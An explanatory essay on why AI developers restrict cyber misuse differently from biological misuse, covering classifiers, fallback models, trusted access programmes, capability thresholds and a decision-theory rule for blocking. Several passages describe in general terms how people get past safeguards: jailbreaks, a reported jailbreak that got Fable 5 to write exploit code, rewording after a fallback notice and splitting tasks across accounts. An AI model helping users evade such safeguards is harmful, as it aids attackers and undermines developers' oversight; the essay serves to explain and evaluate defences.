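# Why AI Safeguards Treat Cyber Misuse Differently from Biological Misuse

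## Dual-use requests and how AI developers restrict them

Companies that develop large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, restrict what the models will help people do. Computer security and biology are among the subjects they restrict most. Both fields produce dual-use requests, whose answers would help both legitimate work and an attack. Developers and governments have nonetheless allowed more help with hacking-related requests than with comparable requests in biology.

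Suppose someone asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which are flaws that weaken its security. The code's owner needs the answer to fix the flaws, but an intruder can use the same answer to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Nothing in the wording of the request shows which of them is asking. OpenAI uses almost the same request to illustrate this difficulty in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

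A vaccine researcher may have good reason to ask a model how to alter a virus's properties, but someone who wants a more dangerous virus could ask the same question. Biologists often have to work with hazardous material even when they are looking for a cure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has faced this problem with its own model, Claude. In May 2026 a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which can cause months of severe pain. The work was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological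 weapons*, noted that such research can lead to vaccines but can also produce more dangerous viruses. Anthropic banned the accounts behind this and similar cases but withheld the researchers' names, partly because it remained unsure what they were trying to do.

### Misuse, uplift and thresholds

Misuse means a person's deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines misuse risk as a combination of the probability of such harm and its magnitude. An attack usually takes a series of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Both probability and magnitude therefore also depend heavily on the attacker's resources and society's defences.

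The risk a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with everything else available to them. This baseline includes textbooks, search engines, hacking tools and other companies' models. A model's ability to answer a dangerous-sounding question is therefore weak evidence of risk by itself. For example, a model that repeats a textbook's account of how viruses mutate gives almost no uplift.

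The baseline for judging how much a model helps an attacker changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the uplift would have been serious. The same trick would yield nothing of value today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A restriction can therefore become unnecessary without any change in the model. A less comfortable consequence is that each developer's release can weaken the case for restricting the next one, since Anthropic includes other publicly available models in the baseline.

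Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. A beginner may gain a great deal from an explanation that an expert would find useless, and a model that speeds up experts may not help someone who cannot judge its output.

Developers turn these ideas into rules by setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a developer's safety policy, at which stronger safeguards become due. In biology, developers have added safeguards before showing that a model gives dangerous uplift. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests often leave this uncertainty because, as NIST observes, a realistic simulation of an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical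 to carry out, so testers have to infer the risk from safer tasks that resemble the real one.

### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse. Developers stack several of them, and each has its own way of failing.

The innermost layer is trained refusal. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals to give weapons instructions, and train the model to imitate them. They then have people compare alternative answers and use those preferences as a reward signal in further training. This works fairly well for plainly malicious requests, such as asking for help stealing passwords. Dual-use requests are harder to judge because the model has little evidence of the user's intent beyond the conversation, where anyone can claim to own the code.

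Refusal training also leaves the underlying ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of AI developers, lists two ways to get around the refusals. Someone who can train the model further may undo them with a targeted set of examples. Someone with ordinary access can try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, sometimes just by reframing the request or adding text to it. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which removes the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker can use it at each step of a plan without having to find a new jailbreak.

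Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. But knowledge of pathogens also helps researchers develop vaccines, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may use the harmless facts that remain to reconstruct what was removed.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and blocks those in a restricted category. To build its biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules on what to block and what to allow, generates training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them. The classifier may miss a harmful request or block a harmless one (a false positive). Anthropic considers misses worse, so it deliberately has the classifier block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. These probably harmless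 requests make up the classifier's safety margin.

A wide margin can block many questions that are safe enough to answer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with a classifier that blocked nearly all biology questions. It later judged most of those questions safe enough to answer and retrained the classifier in August 2026, which cut the number of biology requests diverted from the model by about 85% in its own tests. Professional questions in areas such as virology stayed blocked.

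A better classifier would reduce that waste, but some errors would remain. An attacker can split a task into steps that each look innocent, or spread them over several accounts. Companies also hire professional hackers to test their defences, and many of these hackers' requests would read the same if a criminal sent them. A classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, because the difference, according to Anthropic, lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

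When a safeguard blocks a request, the developer can stop the answer or use fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the weaker model answers in the same conversation, under its own safeguards, and that the user sees a notice of the switch. Someone with a harmless question still gets a decent answer, but fallback protects against misuse only to the extent that the weaker model is less able to help with dangerous tasks.

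An attacker who sees the notice also learns that the classifier has fired, and can reword the request and try again. In biology, such probing costs money because Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output appears. It does not charge for the equivalent cyber blocks, because more of those fall on harmless requests. Some developers have considered concealing the intervention, for instance by slowing the model down or letting it give poor answers, but a legitimate researcher whom the system misjudged would then receive bad information without knowing it.

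Developers monitor use over time to find misuse that a single exchange does not show. Automated systems and human investigators may notice that one user has been gathering the pieces of an attack through questions that each passed the classifier. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse found this way. But monitoring often comes after the model has answered, and it requires records, which developers do not keep under their agreements with some business customers. OpenAI therefore warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may limit access to its more permissive cyber models where it cannot see who is using them and for what.

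An account ban stops further use, but it does not take back earlier answers, and a determined person can return under another name. In the five biology cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026, the users had already evaded controls meant to keep out people from their regions, McPhillips reported for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company also shares what it learns with authorities and other firms where it thinks this appropriate, which may do more than the ban.

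A trusted access programme relaxes these restrictions for users whose identity and work the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals applying for the lowest tier must show a government photo ID. An in-house team that wants help with simulated attacks must provide evidence of its organisation's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Members generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use, and no tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. The process can be quick for an ordinary practitioner. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes running into a block and getting approval a few days after registering.

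Trusted access supplies context that a classifier lacks, and it lets a developer sell one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for trusted users, which are the same model with different safeguards. However, an identity check confirms who someone is but can't reliably predict what they will do. A thief may also take over an approved account. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its own programme, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

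The Frontier Model Forum argues for using many imperfect layers because they should fail independently of one another. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand gets through all three. If the same trick defeats all three, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. It is hard to say how close real safeguards come to one in a thousand, because methods for testing them under real conditions are immature. The layers also protect only the developer's own model, and another company may release a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

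### Who attacks, and what success looks like

A threat model describes the attack a safeguard is meant to stop. NIST asks that it cover the harmful task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow.

Cyber attackers include criminals who want money and groups working for states that want secrets or the power to disrupt. The radio station WDBO reported that the misusers Anthropic identified between December 2025 and August 2026 also included spyware vendors. Attackers would use a model to find a way into a computer system, write the exploit, or move through a network once inside. If they succeed, they gain unauthorized access, which they can use to steal data, demand a ransom or disable a machine. An attacker can succeed on a small scale and repeat the attack elsewhere. The worst attacks sabotage physical systems such as power grids or medical devices.

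Biological misuse involves two kinds of attacker. One is a novice, alone or in a small group, who wants to cause mass harm but lacks the knowledge. Developers had this attacker in mind when they added safeguards in 2025. The other is a trained scientist, perhaps in a state weapons programme, who wants to work faster or make something new. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Either attacker would use a model to plan the work and solve problems along the way. Success means having a working agent that the attacker can make and release, and a single success could be catastrophic.

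The evidence of AI misuse is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. For biology, the evidence consists of tests, intelligence judgements and a handful of suspicious cases in which the developer could not establish the user's aim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers both fields, but it is a company's account of its own customers, which outsiders cannot readily check.

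Cyber and biological misuse both involve people who want to do harm. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control). The Nuclear Threat Initiative draws the same distinction in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, which says the September cases were not about AI systems "running amok". Identity checks and account bans only restrict users, so a developer that fears a model will break into a computer when no user wanted it to needs other measures.

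### Why the lines differ

In autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 would have handled the two opening requests differently. It would have scanned the source code for vulnerabilities itself, but the virus question would have gone to a weaker model if it counted as dual-use virology. A request to turn the vulnerability into an exploit would also have gone to a weaker model, so both fields had restrictions. Why have developers drawn the lines in different places, and should they?

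AI developers can restrict cyber and biological requests differently without being inconsistent, because the same standard can give different answers when the facts differ. It is also hard to tell which requests in the two fields are comparable. Finding a flaw in code may be closer to an actual attack than learning how a virus changes, or further from one.

Several factors could justify treating cyber and biological requests differently, though not all of them favour stricter rules for biology. They are who makes such requests, what attackers can get without the model, what obstacles remain once an attacker has the knowledge to cause harm, how severe and reversible the worst case is, what defenders gain from the same help, how well developers can detect misuse, and what laws and professional norms each field already had.

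## What the safeguards allow in each field, 2025 to 2026

The gap between safeguards in the two fields was widest in 2025. Anthropic began using classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May of that year, but it still had none that blocked hacking requests when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By November 2026 it heavily restricted both fields in its most capable public model. Users could still do more with that model in cyber than in biology, mainly because the safeguards allowed it to search source code for vulnerabilities.

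### The thresholds

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels in each field, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole process of making a dangerous agent through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

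The cyber levels are based on automation and scale. A model reaches High when it removes bottlenecks that limit how far someone can expand cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical when it can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or when it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

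A model that taught a beginner to produce a known pathogen could therefore reach High in biology, but one that taught a beginner to break into a badly protected website would not reach High in cyber. The fixed comparison with 2021 also makes the biology threshold stricter than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't raise the baseline for the next model as existing chatbots let novices do more each year.

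Anthropic's main safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 Anthropic said its limits on use were aimed at "the most dangerous categories of weapons", meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for significant help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones, but no equivalent threshold for cyber. Anthropic rates cyber risk under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In September 2026 it put Mythos 5.1 in that framework's lower risk category, although the model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any Anthropic had released. The formal rating therefore does little to explain why Anthropic now puts strict cyber classifiers on its public models.

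Google DeepMind's thresholds for the two fields are more alike in wording than those of either of the other two companies. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level in either field when its uplift would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The CBRN threshold applies only to uplift for actors with low or medium resources, while the cyber threshold applies to uplift for high-impact attacks by any actor.

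These definitions all leave a lot to judgement, because "meaningful" and "significant" help have no units and a developer has to decide when test results amount to either. Anthropic concluded in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what higher result would have changed the answer. In one of the exercises behind the decision, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can't tell from these results how close the model is to CB-2.

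### Biology first

Before May 2025, Anthropic relied on training its models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. With Claude Opus 4, it added classifiers as a precaution. These were meant to stop the model from guiding someone through a long series of steps towards a weapon, but not to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. They did not cover most ordinary biology or any hacking, since the new measures did "not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN".

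OpenAI followed the same order, with biology before cyber. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology. It first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI, too, made both decisions as a precaution.

The seven months between the two decisions are weak evidence of leniency towards hackers, because OpenAI's two High levels measure different things and models may have come close to the biology level earlier. Anthropic's record is better evidence, since the company chose what its classifiers would cover and left cyber out. In a note to one of its test charts, published in June 2026, Anthropic confirmed that Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards. The company still relied on trained refusals and account bans to stop hackers.

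### Fable 5 and the wide block on biology

Anthropic's approach to cyber changed with Mythos, a new class of models more capable than its Opus models. In April 2026 it released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it would release such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

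Anthropic decided in June that it had the safeguards it needed. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of it. Fable 5 had classifiers for both cyber and biological misuse, and requests they blocked went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

In cyber, the classifiers covered writing exploits and the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving from one machine to the next. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on these tasks. Participants in an external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

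The block on biology was wider still, covering most requests related to biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave two reasons for abandoning its earlier, narrow classifiers. It was now worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with highly risky research, as well as the novices it had worried about in 2025. Its models had also become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

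Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor measure of the burden on any one profession. Someone who used Fable 5 to write business software would rarely have triggered a classifier, while a biologist would have triggered one with most questions.

Trusted users also gained access without the block sooner in cybersecurity than in biology. Project Glasswing's members could use Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted from the day of the launch. Biologists had to wait for a separate programme that Anthropic promised for the following weeks. By late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, that programme had enrolled its first participants, but other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models.

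US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier, which in over 99% of cases blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls.

### Where Anthropic drew the two lines

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts security work into four categories.

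Prohibited uses include making malware, encrypting someone's files for ransom, hiding from antivirus software and tampering with power, water or medical devices. Anthropic groups these together because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evading detection or copying data out of a network, but prohibits them because they are so common in real attacks and can do so much harm.

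The high-risk dual use category covers much of what security professionals do when they imitate an attacker. The main examples are writing exploits and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic also put security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems in this category. It planned for Fable 5 to block all of these uses until the company had better ways to limit access to people it trusted.

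Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of this, but at the time it blocked a large fraction as part of the safety margin, which it had made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Benign uses are the everyday work of keeping systems secure, such as fixing known flaws, installing patches, reading logs and responding to a break-in. Anthropic considers blocking any of this work an error, but such errors occur. The company lists taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, yet warned users in October that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

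Vulnerability finding appears in two of the four categories, depending on how much uplift the model provides. Fable 5 was allowed in principle to find flaws that many other models could find, but Anthropic wanted to block it from finding the very complex ones that usually only top experts can identify. The company took this approach because defenders need to know what to fix, and because it shares the security community's long-held view that such knowledge helps defenders more than attackers.

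Biology has a simpler scheme. Anthropic divides requests into clearly harmful, dual-use and benign, with a safety margin on the benign side of the line. The classifier blocks all clearly harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic has no category of low-risk dual use that it would like to let through. Its examples of dual-use biology are whole subjects (virology, toxicology and molecular design), whereas its cyber list is mostly particular actions.

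A network administrator can do a normal day's work within the benign category. But a chemist's request for help designing a molecule that binds to a tumour goes to a weaker model because it counts as molecular design, even though nothing about it suggests a weapon. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The labels don't match perfectly across the fields. Anthropic counts helping a doctor with a clinical task as benign, but a stricter author might have called some of that help low-risk dual use. The safest comparison is between the jobs people can and can't do with the model.

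### The revisions of August to November 2026

Anthropic had accepted the wide block on biology because waiting for a better classifier would have kept Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. For the August retraining, it described harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. This version went live on 7 August, when Opus 5 also replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

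People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain a symptom or teach them biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Anthropic later described the 85% drop in biology fallbacks as applying to elementary biology and medical questions, which better shows who benefited. Students and patients noticed a large change, but the limits on research did not change.

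The cyber revision in September went further, because it changed the rules as well as the accuracy. Fable 5.1 could be used to discover software vulnerabilities, though it still handed exploit writing and penetration testing to an Opus model. It did the same with searches for flaws in binaries, which are programs in the compiled form that a computer runs. An attacker often has only the binary of someone else's product, while its owner has the source code, so this last restriction falls more heavily on outsiders. (It also falls on honest researchers who study products they didn't write.)

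Anthropic estimated that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It attributed the drop partly to the new permission, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Customers had been pressing for these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes one error that was hard to defend, in which Fable 5.1 treated a plain request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk, although Fable had set up the cloud account itself.

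OpenAI was moving towards tighter cyber controls in the same month, September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, seven months after it first applied the High level. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had reported in June that OpenAI already reserved unrestricted cyber access for vetted users.

Anthropic loosened its classifiers again on 9 November with Fable 5.2. In early testing, cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocked almost the same types of work as Fable 5.1, including penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks.

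If the successive reductions are roughly comparable, biology blocks fell to about 9% of their original level (0.15 × 0.6) and cyber blocks to about 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Biology began from an almost complete block, so there was much more to remove, and its larger reduction doesn't mean it became less restricted than cyber. Both percentages are rough at best because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and different mixes of requests.

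### Who can get what

Whether a professional can do restricted work now depends largely on the trusted access programmes. Before October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level and offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic had promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to add Mythos models. It did so in the October revision, which also introduced three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

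The counterpart for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos under safeguards meant for professional research and development. By late November, both programmes gave members access to the newest model, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to vetted organisations.

OpenAI also runs a programme for each field. Security professionals apply for less restricted cyber access through Daybreak. The company also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, that can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The special access programme for biologists is limited to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, according to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*. OpenAI reviews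 each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Members then get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though some blocks remain.

The table shows what each kind of user could get in autumn 2026. The entries on OpenAI's cyber access are based on Axios' account from June.

| | Unverified user | Verified individual | Verified organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber, Anthropic** | Code review, patching and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code; Fable 5.2 hands penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus 4.8 | Defense Access only, on a paid plan, with fewer blocks and use of Mythos 5.1 | Any of the three tiers, if it qualifies, and Mythos 5.2 |
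| **Cyber, OpenAI** | Public models with cyber restrictions | Unrestricted access for vetted security researchers | Unrestricted access for vetted government and corporate partners |
| **Biology, Anthropic** | Health, education and clinical questions; Fable 5.2 hands most research tasks to Opus 5 | Researchers can apply, but Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted organisations | Mythos 5.2 with safeguards meant for professional research |
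| **Biology, OpenAI** | Public models with standard safeguards | No access through the special programme | More detailed dual-use answers for select institutions |

Organisations admitted to these programmes still face some restrictions. Anthropic's cyber approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems, and a company that wants to use the model on its customers' systems has to apply again for each service. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants whose main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies, because it sees a higher risk that these applicants will pass the capabilities on. For Specialized Access, the highest tier, it reviews every new organisation in depth with the US government.

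### Where cyber is still the more lenient field

The claim that developers restrict cyber less than biology is most accurate for finding vulnerabilities. Anyone can use Anthropic's strongest public model to look for flaws in source code. Biologists have no comparable permission, because requests about the professional parts of their field go to Opus 5 instead.

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and track whether they have been fixed. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. This is safer than open access because customers can scan their own code but don't get general permission to use the model to write exploits. For biology, Anthropic's stated route to Mythos is the Life Sciences Verification Program.

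The claim no longer holds for attack techniques. When an unverified penetration tester asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit, or an unverified virologist asks it a research question, the classifier blocks the request and passes it to a weaker model, even though such requests are a normal part of both jobs. The tester is worse off in one respect, because Anthropic moved biology fallbacks up to Opus 5 in August but was still sending cyber fallbacks to the older Opus 4.8 in November.

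Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken special precautions against cyber misuse of their most capable models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and gave it to cyber defenders first, and OpenAI first used its Critical cyber level for Astra. A year earlier, both companies' special precautions had concerned biology.

Individuals can still get verified more easily in cyber than in biology. An independent bug hunter with a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Successful applicants can use Mythos 5.1, but the higher tiers, including the one for simulated attacks, are closed to individuals. A biologist without an institution can't join OpenAI's special access programme. Anthropic invites life science researchers to apply to its own programme, but it offers access to Mythos only to organisations (*Introducing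 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

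## How to weigh help against harm when deciding what to block

A developer often cannot tell whether a dual-use request comes from an honest user or an attacker, so it has to set one policy for everyone who makes that kind of request. Answering helps both groups, while blocking denies help to honest users in order to stop attackers. The developer can work out when answering is worth it with a short calculation from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

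The calculation uses four quantities. The base rate, q, is the share of people making the request who intend harm. The benefit, b, is the value of the answer to a legitimate user. The uplift, u, is how much the answer raises an attacker's probability of success. The harm, H, is the damage a successful attack does.

A request comes from a legitimate user with probability 1 − q, so answering produces an average benefit of (1 − q)·b. It comes from an attacker with probability q, and the answer then adds u to the chance of losing H, so the expected harm is q·u·H. The developer should answer when

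(1 − q)·b > q·u·H

and block when the expected harm is larger. Like u, b counts only what the model adds, so an honest user who could have found the answer in a textbook loses little from a block.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for a certain kind of help with hacking is an attacker. The help is worth $50 to each of the other 999. It raises the attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 per request. The average benefit is just under $50, so the developer should help.

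Suppose that only one in a million people who ask for a certain kind of help with biology is an attacker. The answer is again worth $50, and it adds only 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, but a successful attack causes a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10,000 per request, so the developer should block these requests, even though attackers are a thousand times rarer than in the cyber case.

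| Invented case | q | u | H | Expected harm per request | Decision if b = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 | Answer |
| Cyber, with ten times the uplift | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100 | Block |
| Biology | 1 in a million | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10,000 | Block |
| Biology, vetted users | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $100 | Block |
| Biology, severe laboratory obstacles | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | $10 trillion | $10 | Answer |

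Even if vetting cuts the share of attackers a hundredfold, the expected harm is still $100, twice the benefit. A trusted access programme could still pass the test if its members benefit more from each answer. For example, an answer that saves a virologist a day's work may be worth $500 to them.

Laboratory obstacles make a bigger difference. If growing and releasing a virus is so hard that good instructions add only one in a million to an attacker's chance of success, the expected harm falls to $10 and the developer should answer. Two people can agree that biological attackers are extremely rare and still disagree about blocking, because one of them thinks that almost any attacker would fail in the laboratory or that the worst outbreak would be much smaller. Much of the dispute about the two fields concerns how much the help adds to an attacker's chance of success (u) and how much harm a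 successful attack would do (H).

The second cyber row could represent a request for a finished exploit, which leaves an attacker with less to do than a list of flaws would. The same rule can therefore allow one cyber request and block another.

The developer would also be much more likely to see harm from cyber requests than from biology requests. In a million cyber requests, 1,000 attackers would carry out ten extra successful attacks, costing $10 million against benefits of about $50 million. In a million biology requests, there would be one attacker, whose chance of causing the pandemic would rise by one in 1,000. A developer that answered all the biology requests would almost certainly see $50 million of benefits and no harm. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that answering was the right policy.

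### Where a classifier should draw the line

A base rate is an average over everyone who makes a kind of request, but a classifier can also use the wording of each request. Let p be the probability, given the wording, that a particular request comes from an attacker. Putting p in place of q and solving for the point where benefit and harm are equal gives the cut-off:

p* = b / (b + u·H)

The classifier should block a request when p is above p*. With the invented figures, the cut-off is about 1 in 200 for cyber and 1 in 200 million for biology. The average cyber request is below its cut-off, so the classifier should allow it unless the wording makes an attacker about five times more likely. The average biology request is far above its cut-off, so the classifier should block it unless the wording makes an attacker 200 times less likely.

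The formula also determines the width of the safety margin. A request is probably harmless when p is below 50%, so the margin contains every request with p between p* and 50%. If u·H equaled b, the cut-off would be 50% and there would be no margin. The margin widens as the model becomes more useful to attackers or the possible harm grows, which fits Anthropic's decision to widen it for Fable 5.

Fallback reduces the benefit lost to a wide margin, because a diverted user loses only the difference in value between the stronger and the weaker model's answers. If the weaker model's answer is worth $45 in the cyber example, b drops to $5, and the developer should divert the request unless u drops as well. It may well drop, because the attacker also gets the weaker model's help.

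No real classifier can locate a cut-off of 1 in 200 million, because its scores only roughly track probability and nobody has enough examples of real biological attackers to check them at that level. This may be one reason Anthropic blocks whole subjects in biology, such as virology.

Attackers can also reword a request until it looks harmless, which the formula doesn't account for. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the safety margin helps here, because a minor jailbreak may get an attacker into the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 export controls was of this kind. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested,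 including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

If those tests were right, u was close to zero and the rule favoured answering. Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, which meant flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The block may have made sense as a way to get the model back on the market, but it probably prevented little harm.

A developer also has to decide whether a classifier is worth having at all. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a test called the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, or q·u·H / ((1 − q)·b) in the notation above. The second measures how well the restriction singles out misuse, mainly by comparing the share of misuses it catches with the share of legitimate uses it blocks by mistake.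 A restriction does more good than harm when the product is above 1.

In the invented cyber example, the first ratio is about 0.2, so a classifier has to be at least five times as likely to block an attacker as an honest user. A classifier that blocks 90% of attackers and 10% of honest users meets this requirement. Over a million requests, it prevents $9 million of harm and costs honest users $5 million. If it blocked 30% of honest users, it would cost them $15 million and would be worse than no classifier. In the biology example, the first ratio is about 200, so even blocking everyone would prevent far more harm than it caused.

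Anderljung and Hazell generally preferred to act after seeing what a person has done with a model's output. They made an exception where acting later would fail and the harm would be large. For models that design toxic molecules, they favoured filtering outputs and an approval process for researchers. For spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), they expected a block to interfere with ordinary writing such as marketing emails, so they leaned towards logging suspicious requests and investigating repeat offenders.

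### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows these numbers. In biology, as NIST points out, there have been so few attacks that even the risk without AI is hard to estimate. A developer can still ask how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision. In the biology example, the harm is two hundred times the benefit, so a moderate error in any one estimate would not matter. But errors in several estimates multiply. If q, u and H were each six times too high, the estimated harm would be 216 times too high, and the developer should have answered.

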